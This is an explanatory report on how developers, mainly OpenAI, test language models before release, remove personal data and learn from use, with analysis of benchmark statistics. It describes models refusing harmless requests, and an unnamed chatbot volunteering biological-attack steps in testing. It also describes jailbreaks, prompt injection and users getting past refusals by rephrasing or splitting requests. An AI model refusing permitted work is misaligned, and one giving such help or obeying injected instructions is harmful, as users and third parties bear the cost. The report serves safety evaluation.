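# Safety testing before release, removal of personal data, and learning from user feedback in large language models

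## The three practices and what would show that they work

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, run on these models. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems for work and study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. These models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and a model that can explain a chemistry lesson may also help someone make a poison.

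Developers say they reduce such harm in three ways. They test each model before releasing it to the public. They remove personal data, meaning information that identifies a living person or can be linked to one, from the text the model learns from. After release, they change the model's behaviour based on how people use it. A developer can do all of this and still not know how much harm it has prevented, because test scores are the easiest thing to measure and they don't measure harm directly.

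### Where the practices fit in the making of a model

Developers first collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which covers a model released in September 2026, lists the company's own web crawler, GPTBot, and data from third parties. Developers then clean the text by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to reduce privacy and copyright violations. Removing personal data is part of this cleaning, which happens before the model is trained.

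In pre-training, the next stage, the developer runs the text through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no consistent way of using it. OpenAI's research page *GPT-4* explains that the training text contains correct and incorrect solutions, strong and weak reasoning, and many ideologies, so a base model may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted.

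In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of responses steer the model towards responses they prefer. Pre-release testing happens both during and after this stage, because developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI built automated tests to compare successive versions during training, and aimed them partly at the kinds of content it was already working to reduce. A developer may therefore have seen earlier versions of a published score and trained the model to improve it.

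The developer then builds the model into a product, often adding parts such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or responses, and releases it. Afterwards, the developer gathers feedback, watches for misuse and issues updates. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company puts so much weight on this last stage. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump, and on that view it made sense to hold models back, as the company did at first with GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and to learn something about each one from the one before.

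That argument holds only where a developer can still correct its mistakes. Once a model's weights have been released for download, nobody can recall them, and people can run the model where no one is monitoring. Developers can use what they learn from its use to improve a later model, but they cannot fix the copies people already have.

### OpenAI's statement of April 2023

OpenAI published an early account naming all three practices on 5 April 2023, three weeks after it released GPT-4. The company was under some pressure at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) reported that the statement came hours after US President Joe Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. In March, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a halt to development.

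OpenAI reported in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it worked for more than six months to make GPT-4 safer before release. It said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual content. It also said it removed personal information from training data "where feasible". It conceded that what it can learn in a laboratory is limited, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology.

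The six months measure effort, not what the work changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes some of that work (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, published with the model). Training ended in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, who probed the model in repeated rounds as the company added safeguards. Showing what the work changed would require comparing the model before and after. The card does compare an early version with the launch version, but OpenAI describes the printed examples as cherry-picked to illustrate particular concerns.

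The 82% reduction was measured in a test. For evaluations of this kind, OpenAI used prompts designed to elicit content that its policy forbids, then used classifiers and human reviewers to identify the responses that contained it. The reduction is relative, so it could be a fall from 50 failures in 100 prompts to 9, or from 5 to 0.9. It applies to forbidden requests made in roughly the way the test makes them, and it doesn't measure how often people make such requests. It also can't be attributed to the safety work alone, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in other ways.

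According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, while GPT-4 did so 0.73% of the time. OpenAI added that users could still obtain forbidden content through "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

On its research page, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on "internal adversarial factuality evaluations", while the technical report gives the gain as 19 percentage points. Together, the figures imply that GPT-3.5 scored a little under 50% (0.19 divided by 0.40 is roughly 0.475) and GPT-4 about two thirds, so that GPT-4 still failed on about one question in three.

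The questions were hard on purpose. To measure false claims about the world, OpenAI started from real-world material flagged as untrue and worked out correct answers where it could. If most of that material came from GPT-3.5, the comparison somewhat favoured the newer model, because the older one would have been tested on its own mistakes. Either way, the result does not mean that an ordinary user would see 40% more true answers. OpenAI's product page for GPT-4 qualified both percentages with the words "on our internal evaluations", which the April statement left out.

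TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model prefers true statements to appealing false ones, provides better evidence that post-training itself helped. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but the version after RLHF did much better. Both GPT-4 versions share the same underlying model, so the gain between them came from post-training. Some doubt remains because OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had not checked whether the post-training data contained the test's questions.

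An outside test published within a week of GPT-4's release suggested the opposite. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts, based on 100 false narratives from the database of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. GPT-3.5 produced 80 of the falsehoods and GPT-4 produced all 100. Disclaimers appeared in 51 of GPT-3.5's responses and 23 of GPT-4's.

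This does not contradict OpenAI's factuality score, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI tested whether the model's answers were accurate, while many of NewsGuard's prompts explicitly requested a falsehood, such as an article in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it went on to debunk itself. A model can become more accurate and also more likely to write a convincing falsehood on request. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) noted that Microsoft backs NewsGuard and had also invested heavily in OpenAI, so NewsGuard had no obvious commercial motive for a hostile result.

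OpenAI said it removes personal data "where feasible", which sets no threshold, and it did not report how much it had removed or missed. It said it also trains models to refuse requests for private people's information and responds to individuals who ask for deletion. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT improves by further training on the conversations people have with it. People put personal details into those conversations, so learning from user feedback can bring in the kind of material that the removal takes out, a conflict the statement does not address.

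### The main kinds of harmful output

Here, a harmful output is a response or action that is unsafe under the developer's policy or a named outside standard. Deciding what counts as unsafe has downsides. The *GPT-4 System Card* gives the example of a biased classifier that allows a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but marks it as unsafe when the characters are queer. It also notes that its assessment of content leaves out the context of use, which plays a key part in whether the content harms anyone.

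Help with violence or crime is the most familiar kind of harmful output. Before OpenAI added its safeguards, GPT-4 would give advice useful for planning attacks and finding sites that sell illegal goods. OpenAI's pre-release testing also covered computer intrusion and weapons. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

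Harm to vulnerable users is harder to spot in a transcript. Encouragement of self-harm is the obvious case, but a conversation can also be harmful even if no single sentence in it is forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra treats high-severity situations as a separate problem when the risk emerges from the wider context and the user never makes an explicit request. It also reports on age-appropriate limits for users under 18.

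A model can expose private people by repeating personal data from its training text or by inferring information about them. GPT-4 could match a phone number to an email address at Rutgers University because the number's area code was in New Jersey, and could explain the link. OpenAI warned that such reasoning, combined with outside data, could be used to try to identify individuals. Models can also harm people by making false statements about them. SiliconANGLE described how ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.

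The newest kind involves actions. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's files, and it can do damage before a person can step in. OpenAI lists unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access among the failures it tests for. An agent may wrongly delete a folder and still send the user a polite final message, so checking only the message will miss the harm.

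### Three levels of evidence

The first level is the failure rate on a test. Testers give the model a set of prompts, and a grader, usually another model but sometimes a person, labels each response as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports separate automatic checks of whether the model avoided unsafe output and whether it answered harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Without the second check, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. An early version of GPT-4 did this when a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes.

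The error rate measured in a test depends heavily on who chose the prompts. For its later model GPT-5.6, OpenAI built tests around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also stated, in a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

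The second level is the failure rate in production traffic, meaning real conversations between users and a released model. This rate reflects what people ask, how often, and how persistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps, which a test that tries each prompt once will not detect.

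The third is harm in the world, such as somebody taking the wrong dose, losing money or losing their reputation. It depends on what happens after the model produces its output, and much of that is outside the developer's control. During the testing of GPT-4, an expert connected the model to chemistry and purchasing tools, used a harmless leukaemia drug as the starting point, and tried to buy one of the compounds the model proposed. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package still reached the expert's home, for reasons OpenAI could not establish. Scoring the model's responses would not have revealed the address requirement or its failure to stop the delivery.

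The first rate can fall while the third stays the same. OpenAI described one way this can happen when it warned that false statements can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot about doses of medicine. Users of the old model check half of its answers against the packet and catch every error in the answers they check, but the new model is right so often that they stop checking.

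| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 hard test questions | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 real questions | 20 | 10 |
| Share of answers that users check | Half | None |
| Wrong doses taken per 1,000 real questions | 10 | 10 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had halved errors, both on the test and in real use, even though just as many people as before would take the wrong dose.

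Few people outside the companies can follow a model through all three levels. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it, as NewsGuard did. But OpenAI acknowledged on its alignment research blog that outside evaluators generally lack evidence from production traffic, because real conversations are private and laboratories usually cannot share them. The public learns of harm mostly through single cases, like the law professor's. Such a case proves that the harm can happen, but without a count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong, no one can tell from it how often the harm occurs or whether the next model does better.

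## Testing a model on fixed sets of prompts before release

In the simplest kind of pre-release testing, the developer gives each new model the same set of prompts and counts the responses that break the developer's rules. Fixed prompts make it easier to compare one model with the next than improvised ones do. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the results help the company decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, and what to work on in the next round of safety training. The company acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means only that the model scored better on a set of tests people designed.

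### One test from start to finish

In August 2026 OpenAI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, before putting them into ChatGPT. One test measured how they respond when a teenager asks about dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods such as alcohol.

Testers need a written policy to decide which responses fail. OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods for users it believes are under 18. A response that would pass for an adult can therefore fail if the user is 15.

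OpenAI then collected some of the most challenging prompts it could derive from real conversations, including adversarial ones. A prompt in such a set can be a whole conversation that stops just before the reply being tested. The model writes that reply, and the grader judges only that reply.

Test results can depend on how much reasoning the model is set to do before it replies. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, and tested for dangerous abilities at the highest setting to find the upper limit. The same release gave paying users a slider to control the model's reasoning effort, so some of them use it at settings that the safety scores don't cover.

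A grader labelled each response, and OpenAI calculated the share that did not break its policy. In August it called this figure "not_unsafe". By September it was calling it the safe completion rate and counting the model's actions as well as its words. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, the previous ChatGPT model scored 0.725 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.865, so failures fell from 27.5% of responses to 13.5%.

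When comparing a new model with older ones, OpenAI uses scores from the latest versions of the older models. It warns against comparing a new score with one from an old system card, because policies, graders and prompts change in the meantime.

Anthropic describes the purpose of a safety test a little differently, as assessing whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. This includes cases where nobody intends harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A safe completion rate doesn't measure severity, because each response is scored only on whether it breaks the policy. OpenAI partly makes up for this by reporting a separate score for each kind of content, but within a category a borderline response and a seriously harmful one count the same.

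### Errors made by graders

Graders make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a hypothetical model breaks the policy in 20 of 1,000 responses, and the grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses. It reports about 38 failures, of which about 20 are false alarms. If the next model breaks the policy only 10 times, the same grader reports about 29 failures, so the published failure rate falls by only about a quarter even though the number of bad responses has halved.

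A grader can also reward something other than what the developer meant to measure. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of answers to health questions, scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for answers shorter than that.

The correction was problematic for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the family that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Its answers averaged 977 characters, about 45% fewer than its predecessor's. Its raw score was 47.1, down from the predecessor's 55.6, and the correction raised it to 53.2, compared with 57.0 for the older model. OpenAI noted that the new answers were shorter than any it had used to calibrate the correction, and that they covered fewer of the details on the list. The score doesn't show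 whether a patient would be worse off without those details or would prefer the shorter answer.

Test results also depend on what is counted. OpenAI tests for factual errors using a grader model with web access, which measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. If every response contained 20 claims, one of them wrong, the error rate would be 5% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

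Sometimes a model's scores are wrong because the developer set up the test incorrectly. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in its family, on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later, it revised the HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

### Why a safety score needs a refusal score beside it

A refusal counts as a safe completion, as does a careful, useful answer, so developers also measure over-refusal with prompts that look risky but are harmless. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 separates the two measures, using one set of requests that violate Anthropic's policy and another of benign requests on sensitive subjects.

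In OpenAI's biology tests for the GPT-6 family, the two scores moved in opposite directions. "Dual-use" requests are ones that could help with legitimate work or with causing harm.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
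| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.6% | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

GPT-6 Luna mishandled 1.5% of the severe requests, down from 5.4% for its predecessor, but refused 4.2% of the harmless ones, up from 1.1%. The value of this tradeoff depends on how common each kind of request is. If one biology question in 10,000 is severe, then out of a million questions the new model would give about four fewer dangerous answers and refuse about 31,000 more harmless questions. The second number is probably too high, because testers choose borderline harmless prompts and most real questions aren't borderline. Neither score measures severity, so someone still has to judge how many harmless questions it is acceptable to refuse to prevent one dangerous answer.

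OpenAI reports that on its broader tests, every GPT-6 model made a "Pareto improvement" over the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models, meaning it handled harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. The biology results don't fit that description, though an average over many subjects can still improve when a model gets worse for people who work in one of them. OpenAI acknowledges the modest increase in over-refusals in biology and adds that some of Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

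### Saturated sets and difficult ones

Once every recent model passes almost every prompt in a fixed set, the set is saturated and can no longer be used to tell a better model from a worse one. This happened to OpenAI's older "Standard" sets and to one of its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.998 on the prompt injection test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. OpenAI had dropped the test by the time it published the GPT-6 Astra card.

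Developers move on from easy prompt sets because models rarely fail on them, and low failure rates are hard to compare. To tell a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, with the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester needs about 200 prompts for each model. To tell 0.2% from 0.1% takes more than 23,000, even though one model still fails half as often as the other. At these low rates, the grader must also make almost no mistakes.

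OpenAI replaced the Standard sets with "Production Benchmarks", deliberately hard tests built from real conversations that its models handled poorly. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, scored only 0.604 on depictions of gore.

Readers can infer very little about ordinary conversations from failure rates on prompts chosen this way. If conversations this hard made up one in 10,000 real ones, a model that failed 4% of them would produce four such failures per million conversations. Easier conversations would add some more, but outsiders don't know how many, or how common the hard ones are. Choosing prompts this way also favours the newer model, because nobody has yet seen the mistakes that only it makes. This bias may have helped GPT-4 in OpenAI's factuality test.

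OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, to check whether the model's own behaviour is good enough. Suppose a filter stops nine out of ten bad responses. If the model's rate of bad responses doubled from 2% to 4%, a test of the whole product would show a rise from only 0.2% to 0.4%, which a small set of prompts could easily miss. However, the published score describes the model without its safeguards, which most users never encounter. OpenAI made an exception for GPT-6 Astra's under-18 tests, which it ran with its protections for that age group in place.

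### What a clean result allows

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A model that fails in three of every 1,000 conversations would still pass the whole test about one time in 20, so a tester who wants 95% confidence can't rule out that failure rate. Over 100 million similar conversations, it would mean about 300,000 failures.

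For any large set, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. A developer that wanted to show a failure rate below one in a million would need about three million prompts and no failures. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, but the test can't show whether it is.

Even the 0.3% limit relies on assumptions that real sets don't fully meet. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 situations, each worded ten ways, and the model responds alike to each version, they provide only as much information as 100 prompts, and the limit rises to 3%. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the limit for 1,000 independent prompts rises from 0.3% to about 0.375%. The calculation also applies only to conversations like the ones in the set.

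Some published sets seem to be much smaller than 1,000. In OpenAI's August table, the six models score 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906 on extremism, which is what three, four and five failures out of 53 conversations would give. A much larger set could produce the same rounded scores, so the match is only suggestive. If the set does have 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the model it replaced (0.906 against 0.943) because it failed on two more of them.

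OpenAI describes that difference as not statistically significant, and says the same about a drop in GPT-6 Sol's extremism score in September. Both statements can be correct, but they offer little reassurance because the test is so small. With 53 conversations, a doubling of a model's true failure rate from 6% to 12% would produce a significant difference only about one time in five.

The under-18 scores in the August card raise a similar doubt. OpenAI reports gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, but also writes that it observed no statistically significant differences from the older models. Failures on age-restricted goods had halved, which would be statistically insignificant only if the test set contained no more than about 60 independent conversations. Either the evidence for the improvement is weak or OpenAI's statement about significance is a mistake.

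### From scores to a release

OpenAI publishes score thresholds for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the threshold for "High" capability is 31%, and GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1%. The model fell short of the High threshold on some other biology tests, but OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry anyway and added the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a company report on those safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

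A test can sometimes stop a model before it reaches the public. Because GPT-6 Astra was able to break into computer systems, OpenAI required it to go through what it calls "blocking" tests of its behaviour before staff could use it widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate headings for the tests it used to assess High or Critical capability and for "additional informational assessments".

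Ordinary content safety has no such published threshold. OpenAI writes that the model's behaviour should meet its "safety bar", but the only guidance in its score tables is that higher is better. Readers therefore can't tell how far a score would have to fall to delay a launch.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore (0.765 against 0.827) and disallowed sexual content (0.914 against 0.970). OpenAI explained that a further safeguard outside the model is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. The model also did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI had seen no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model online. These are reasonable grounds for a release if the outer safeguard works and the online trial was large enough to detect an increase, but the tables don't include the scores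 that would show whether either is true.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, which had scored higher than its GPT-5.6 counterpart in five of the six under-18 categories and lower on self-harm. OpenAI described the drop as not statistically significant. As with the extremism scores, that could mean that the model's performance had not changed or that the prompt set was too small to detect a change.

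OpenAI had described the GPT-5.6 models' under-18 results as strong, but an outside group judged the product that teenagers use much more harshly. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported on 8 October that Common Sense Media had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Both assessments can be sincere, because OpenAI counts responses that break its own rules and compares the count with that of an older model, whereas a child safety group asks whether it would let a child use the product. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.64 to 0.81 on eating disorders, but it still gives a forbidden response to about one in five hard prompts on that topic.

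The time available for testing affects how useful these scores are. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models, down from months previously. It also reported complaints that some tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the released one. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched.

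Automation makes testing on fixed sets of prompts fast, because a company can run them on many computers at once. It helps less with reading the failures, writing prompts for a new kind of risk, or fixing a problem and testing again. A company on a short schedule may therefore report results for every existing set but skip the work that would have led to a new one.

Developers of the largest models now also have legal duties. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework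 for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Neither law sets a minimum safe completion rate, so a lower score would not by itself violate either law.

### The objection that developers train to the test

If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it scores well on the same tests, the scores become a less reliable guide to what they are meant to measure, even if nobody cheats. Anthropic warns that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

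Choosing the best of several versions of a model on a fixed set of prompts can by itself inflate the reported safety score. Suppose ten versions would each fail 10% of the time on a very large test. If the developer tries them all on the same 100 prompts and releases the one that does best, that version will usually have only five or six failures, by luck. The system card would then report a safe completion rate of about 95%, but on a new set of 100 prompts the rate would drop back to around 90%.

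Training has a stronger effect than selection because it can fix a model's behaviour on the exact prompts in the set without changing its behaviour on similar ones. This may explain GPT-6 Astra's under-18 results. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built its rules for teenagers into the model's post-training. Astra then improved in all six categories, with the largest gains in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lowest: eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Either finding and repairing the model's real weaknesses or training on examples that closely resembled the test would be expected to produce this pattern.

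Developers can separate the two explanations by testing on material that played no part in training. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreak resistance, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also revised the Astra card six days after release to clarify which tests of the model's conduct it had written after training. Every score should come with this information, because a pass is much stronger evidence when the test could not have influenced training.

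OpenAI's tests of hacking ability suggest how much new test material can change a result. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it, but OpenAI suspects that this is too high because the model may have seen those flaws in its training text. On an internal version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Sol's best success rate was 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna fell from 43.4% to zero. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, which could explain part of the gap. Here, too, a high score means a more dangerous model, so familiarity with the flaws would lead testers to overestimate the danger. On a test of safe behaviour, it would make a model look safer than it is.

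A held-out test becomes less useful once a developer has seen the result and changed the model in response, because the test is then part of the process it was meant to check. New tests have to replace it, and OpenAI keeps adding them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October, lists MentalHealthBench and a test called "Blocker Deception", neither of which appears in the September results for the same two models. Changing tests every few months makes them harder to train for, but new tests have no earlier results, so it is also harder to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's. Running the old model on the new test partly restores the comparison.

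## Adversarial testing by people, automated attackers and outside bodies

In red teaming, people or models try to make a model behave harmfully, choosing each message based on the model's last answer. They can try another approach after a refusal, or press further when an answer gives away something useful. Red teaming can therefore uncover kinds of failure that the writers of a fixed set of prompts did not think to test for, and show how well a refusal holds up against someone who keeps trying.

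An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test its model, according to *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests*. In a conversation about a biological attack, the chatbot volunteered steps he had not requested. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, as quoted in SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026). The company then added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Nobody has named the company, so other experts cannot check whether the safeguards worked.

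### Human experts and automated attackers

Developers hire specialists who can judge whether a dangerous answer would work. A chemist, for example, can tell a usable procedure from one that only sounds right, which a grader model may fail to do. But specialists are expensive and slow, and developers need them again for each new model. Even the 50 or more people who probed GPT-4 could try only a tiny fraction of what its users would later try.

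An automated attacker is a model used to attack another model. The developer gives it a goal, such as obtaining forbidden advice, and it writes a message, reads the reply and adjusts its next message. A grader then decides whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI calls its attacker GPT-Red. Such a system can hold many conversations at once and repeat work that would bore a human tester, but it may keep returning to the kinds of attack that worked in its training. Its results also depend on how accurate the grader is. In tests with attackers that hold long conversations, OpenAI scores a reply by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request, so a reply that sounds alarming but is useless counts for less.

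Automated testers can also simulate users who mean no harm. OpenAI does this in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Each simulated user responds to the model's latest message, which can reveal problems that appear only late in a conversation. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policy. This share can be high even when many conversations contain a violation. If 2% of messages broke the policy, independently of one another, about a third of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation.

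OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests, like its Production Benchmarks, without the safeguards that surround the model, so an attack that succeeds in testing might fail in ChatGPT.

### From a found failure to a regression test

When a red team finds a failure, the developer can turn the failed conversation into training material by pairing the attack with a better response, and often by generating variations on the attack. After training, the developer can run the original attack against every later version of the model. This is a regression test, which software engineers use to check that a fault they have fixed has not come back.

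OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against attacks from GPT-Red, tested it on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and then tested it against OpenAI's newest automated attackers. Each round should make the model harder to break, which gives the attackers a harder target to train against.

Passing a regression test shows that an old attack has stopped working, but gives little information about new ones. The model might have learned only to recognise GPT-Red's usual attacks. To find out, a developer needs a held-out attacker, meaning one whose attacks were not used in training. OpenAI used one for half of its fixed jailbreak prompts. It also used held-out attackers in its longer conversations, and describes these as quite different from the attackers used in training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, so it had probably learned something more general than how to spot one attacker.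 However, OpenAI also built the held-out attackers, and they may miss the same weaknesses as GPT-Red, so attacks from outside the company are a harder test.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every attempt fails.

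| Chance of success per attempt | After 15 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Someone who can try 100 times will probably get through a model that resists 99% of attacks. In its tests with longer conversations, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts allowed.

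The formula also shows why developers suspend accounts. Suspension can reduce the number of attempts, though it doesn't make the model better at refusing. Cutting attempts from 100 to 15 would lower the attacker's chance of success from 63% to 14%, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% with one attempt per scenario and still 1% with 100, because repeating the attack doesn't help in the other 99.

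Results also depend on who is attacking. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymised models. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, although someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one success if every message had an equal and independent chance. Many of the others may have stopped after a few messages, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that skill and persistence varied a great deal. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break and 11.4% of the time against the easiest.

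### The Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra

For OpenAI's system card, Gray Swan also tested how well GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions for an agent may want to steal or destroy data, take over a computer system or make an unauthorised payment. Suspending accounts offers less protection against such attacks, because the attacker does not need an account and can plant instructions in many places.

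The test used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held between January and April 2026. They covered coding, tool use and computer use. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the attempts were independent, these figures would imply success rates of about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 45% for Astra and 88% for Sol. The true chances are probably lower, since some scenarios are likely to be much easier to attack than others, but a persistent attacker's chance of success could still exceed 8.5%.

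OpenAI's internal results looked much better. In its tests with GPT-Red, the share of hidden-instruction attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of a success over 15 attempts fell only about threefold. OpenAI had trained Astra with GPT-Red's help, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker. The two tests also used different scenarios and counted success differently, which may explain some of the gap. Gray Swan's result is the better guide to how well Astra will withstand unfamiliar attackers.

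Contestants developed the attacks months before OpenAI released Astra in September, so they could not adapt them to Astra's replies. Someone who could study Astra might find better ones. However, Gray Swan selected these attacks, and an ordinary criminal's first effort would probably do worse.

### Rival developers, government institutes and embedded assessors

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the other could examine the underlying behaviour.

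OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than o3 or Anthropic's own models did.

A rival's private tests are useful because the developer has had no chance to train its models against them. A rival also has a commercial interest in the result, although in this exchange each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models. The bigger limitation was that the exchange covered models the public could already use, so it could not have delayed their release.

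Government institutes sometimes get earlier or deeper access than customers do. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attack that combined these flaws with a weakness in the model succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

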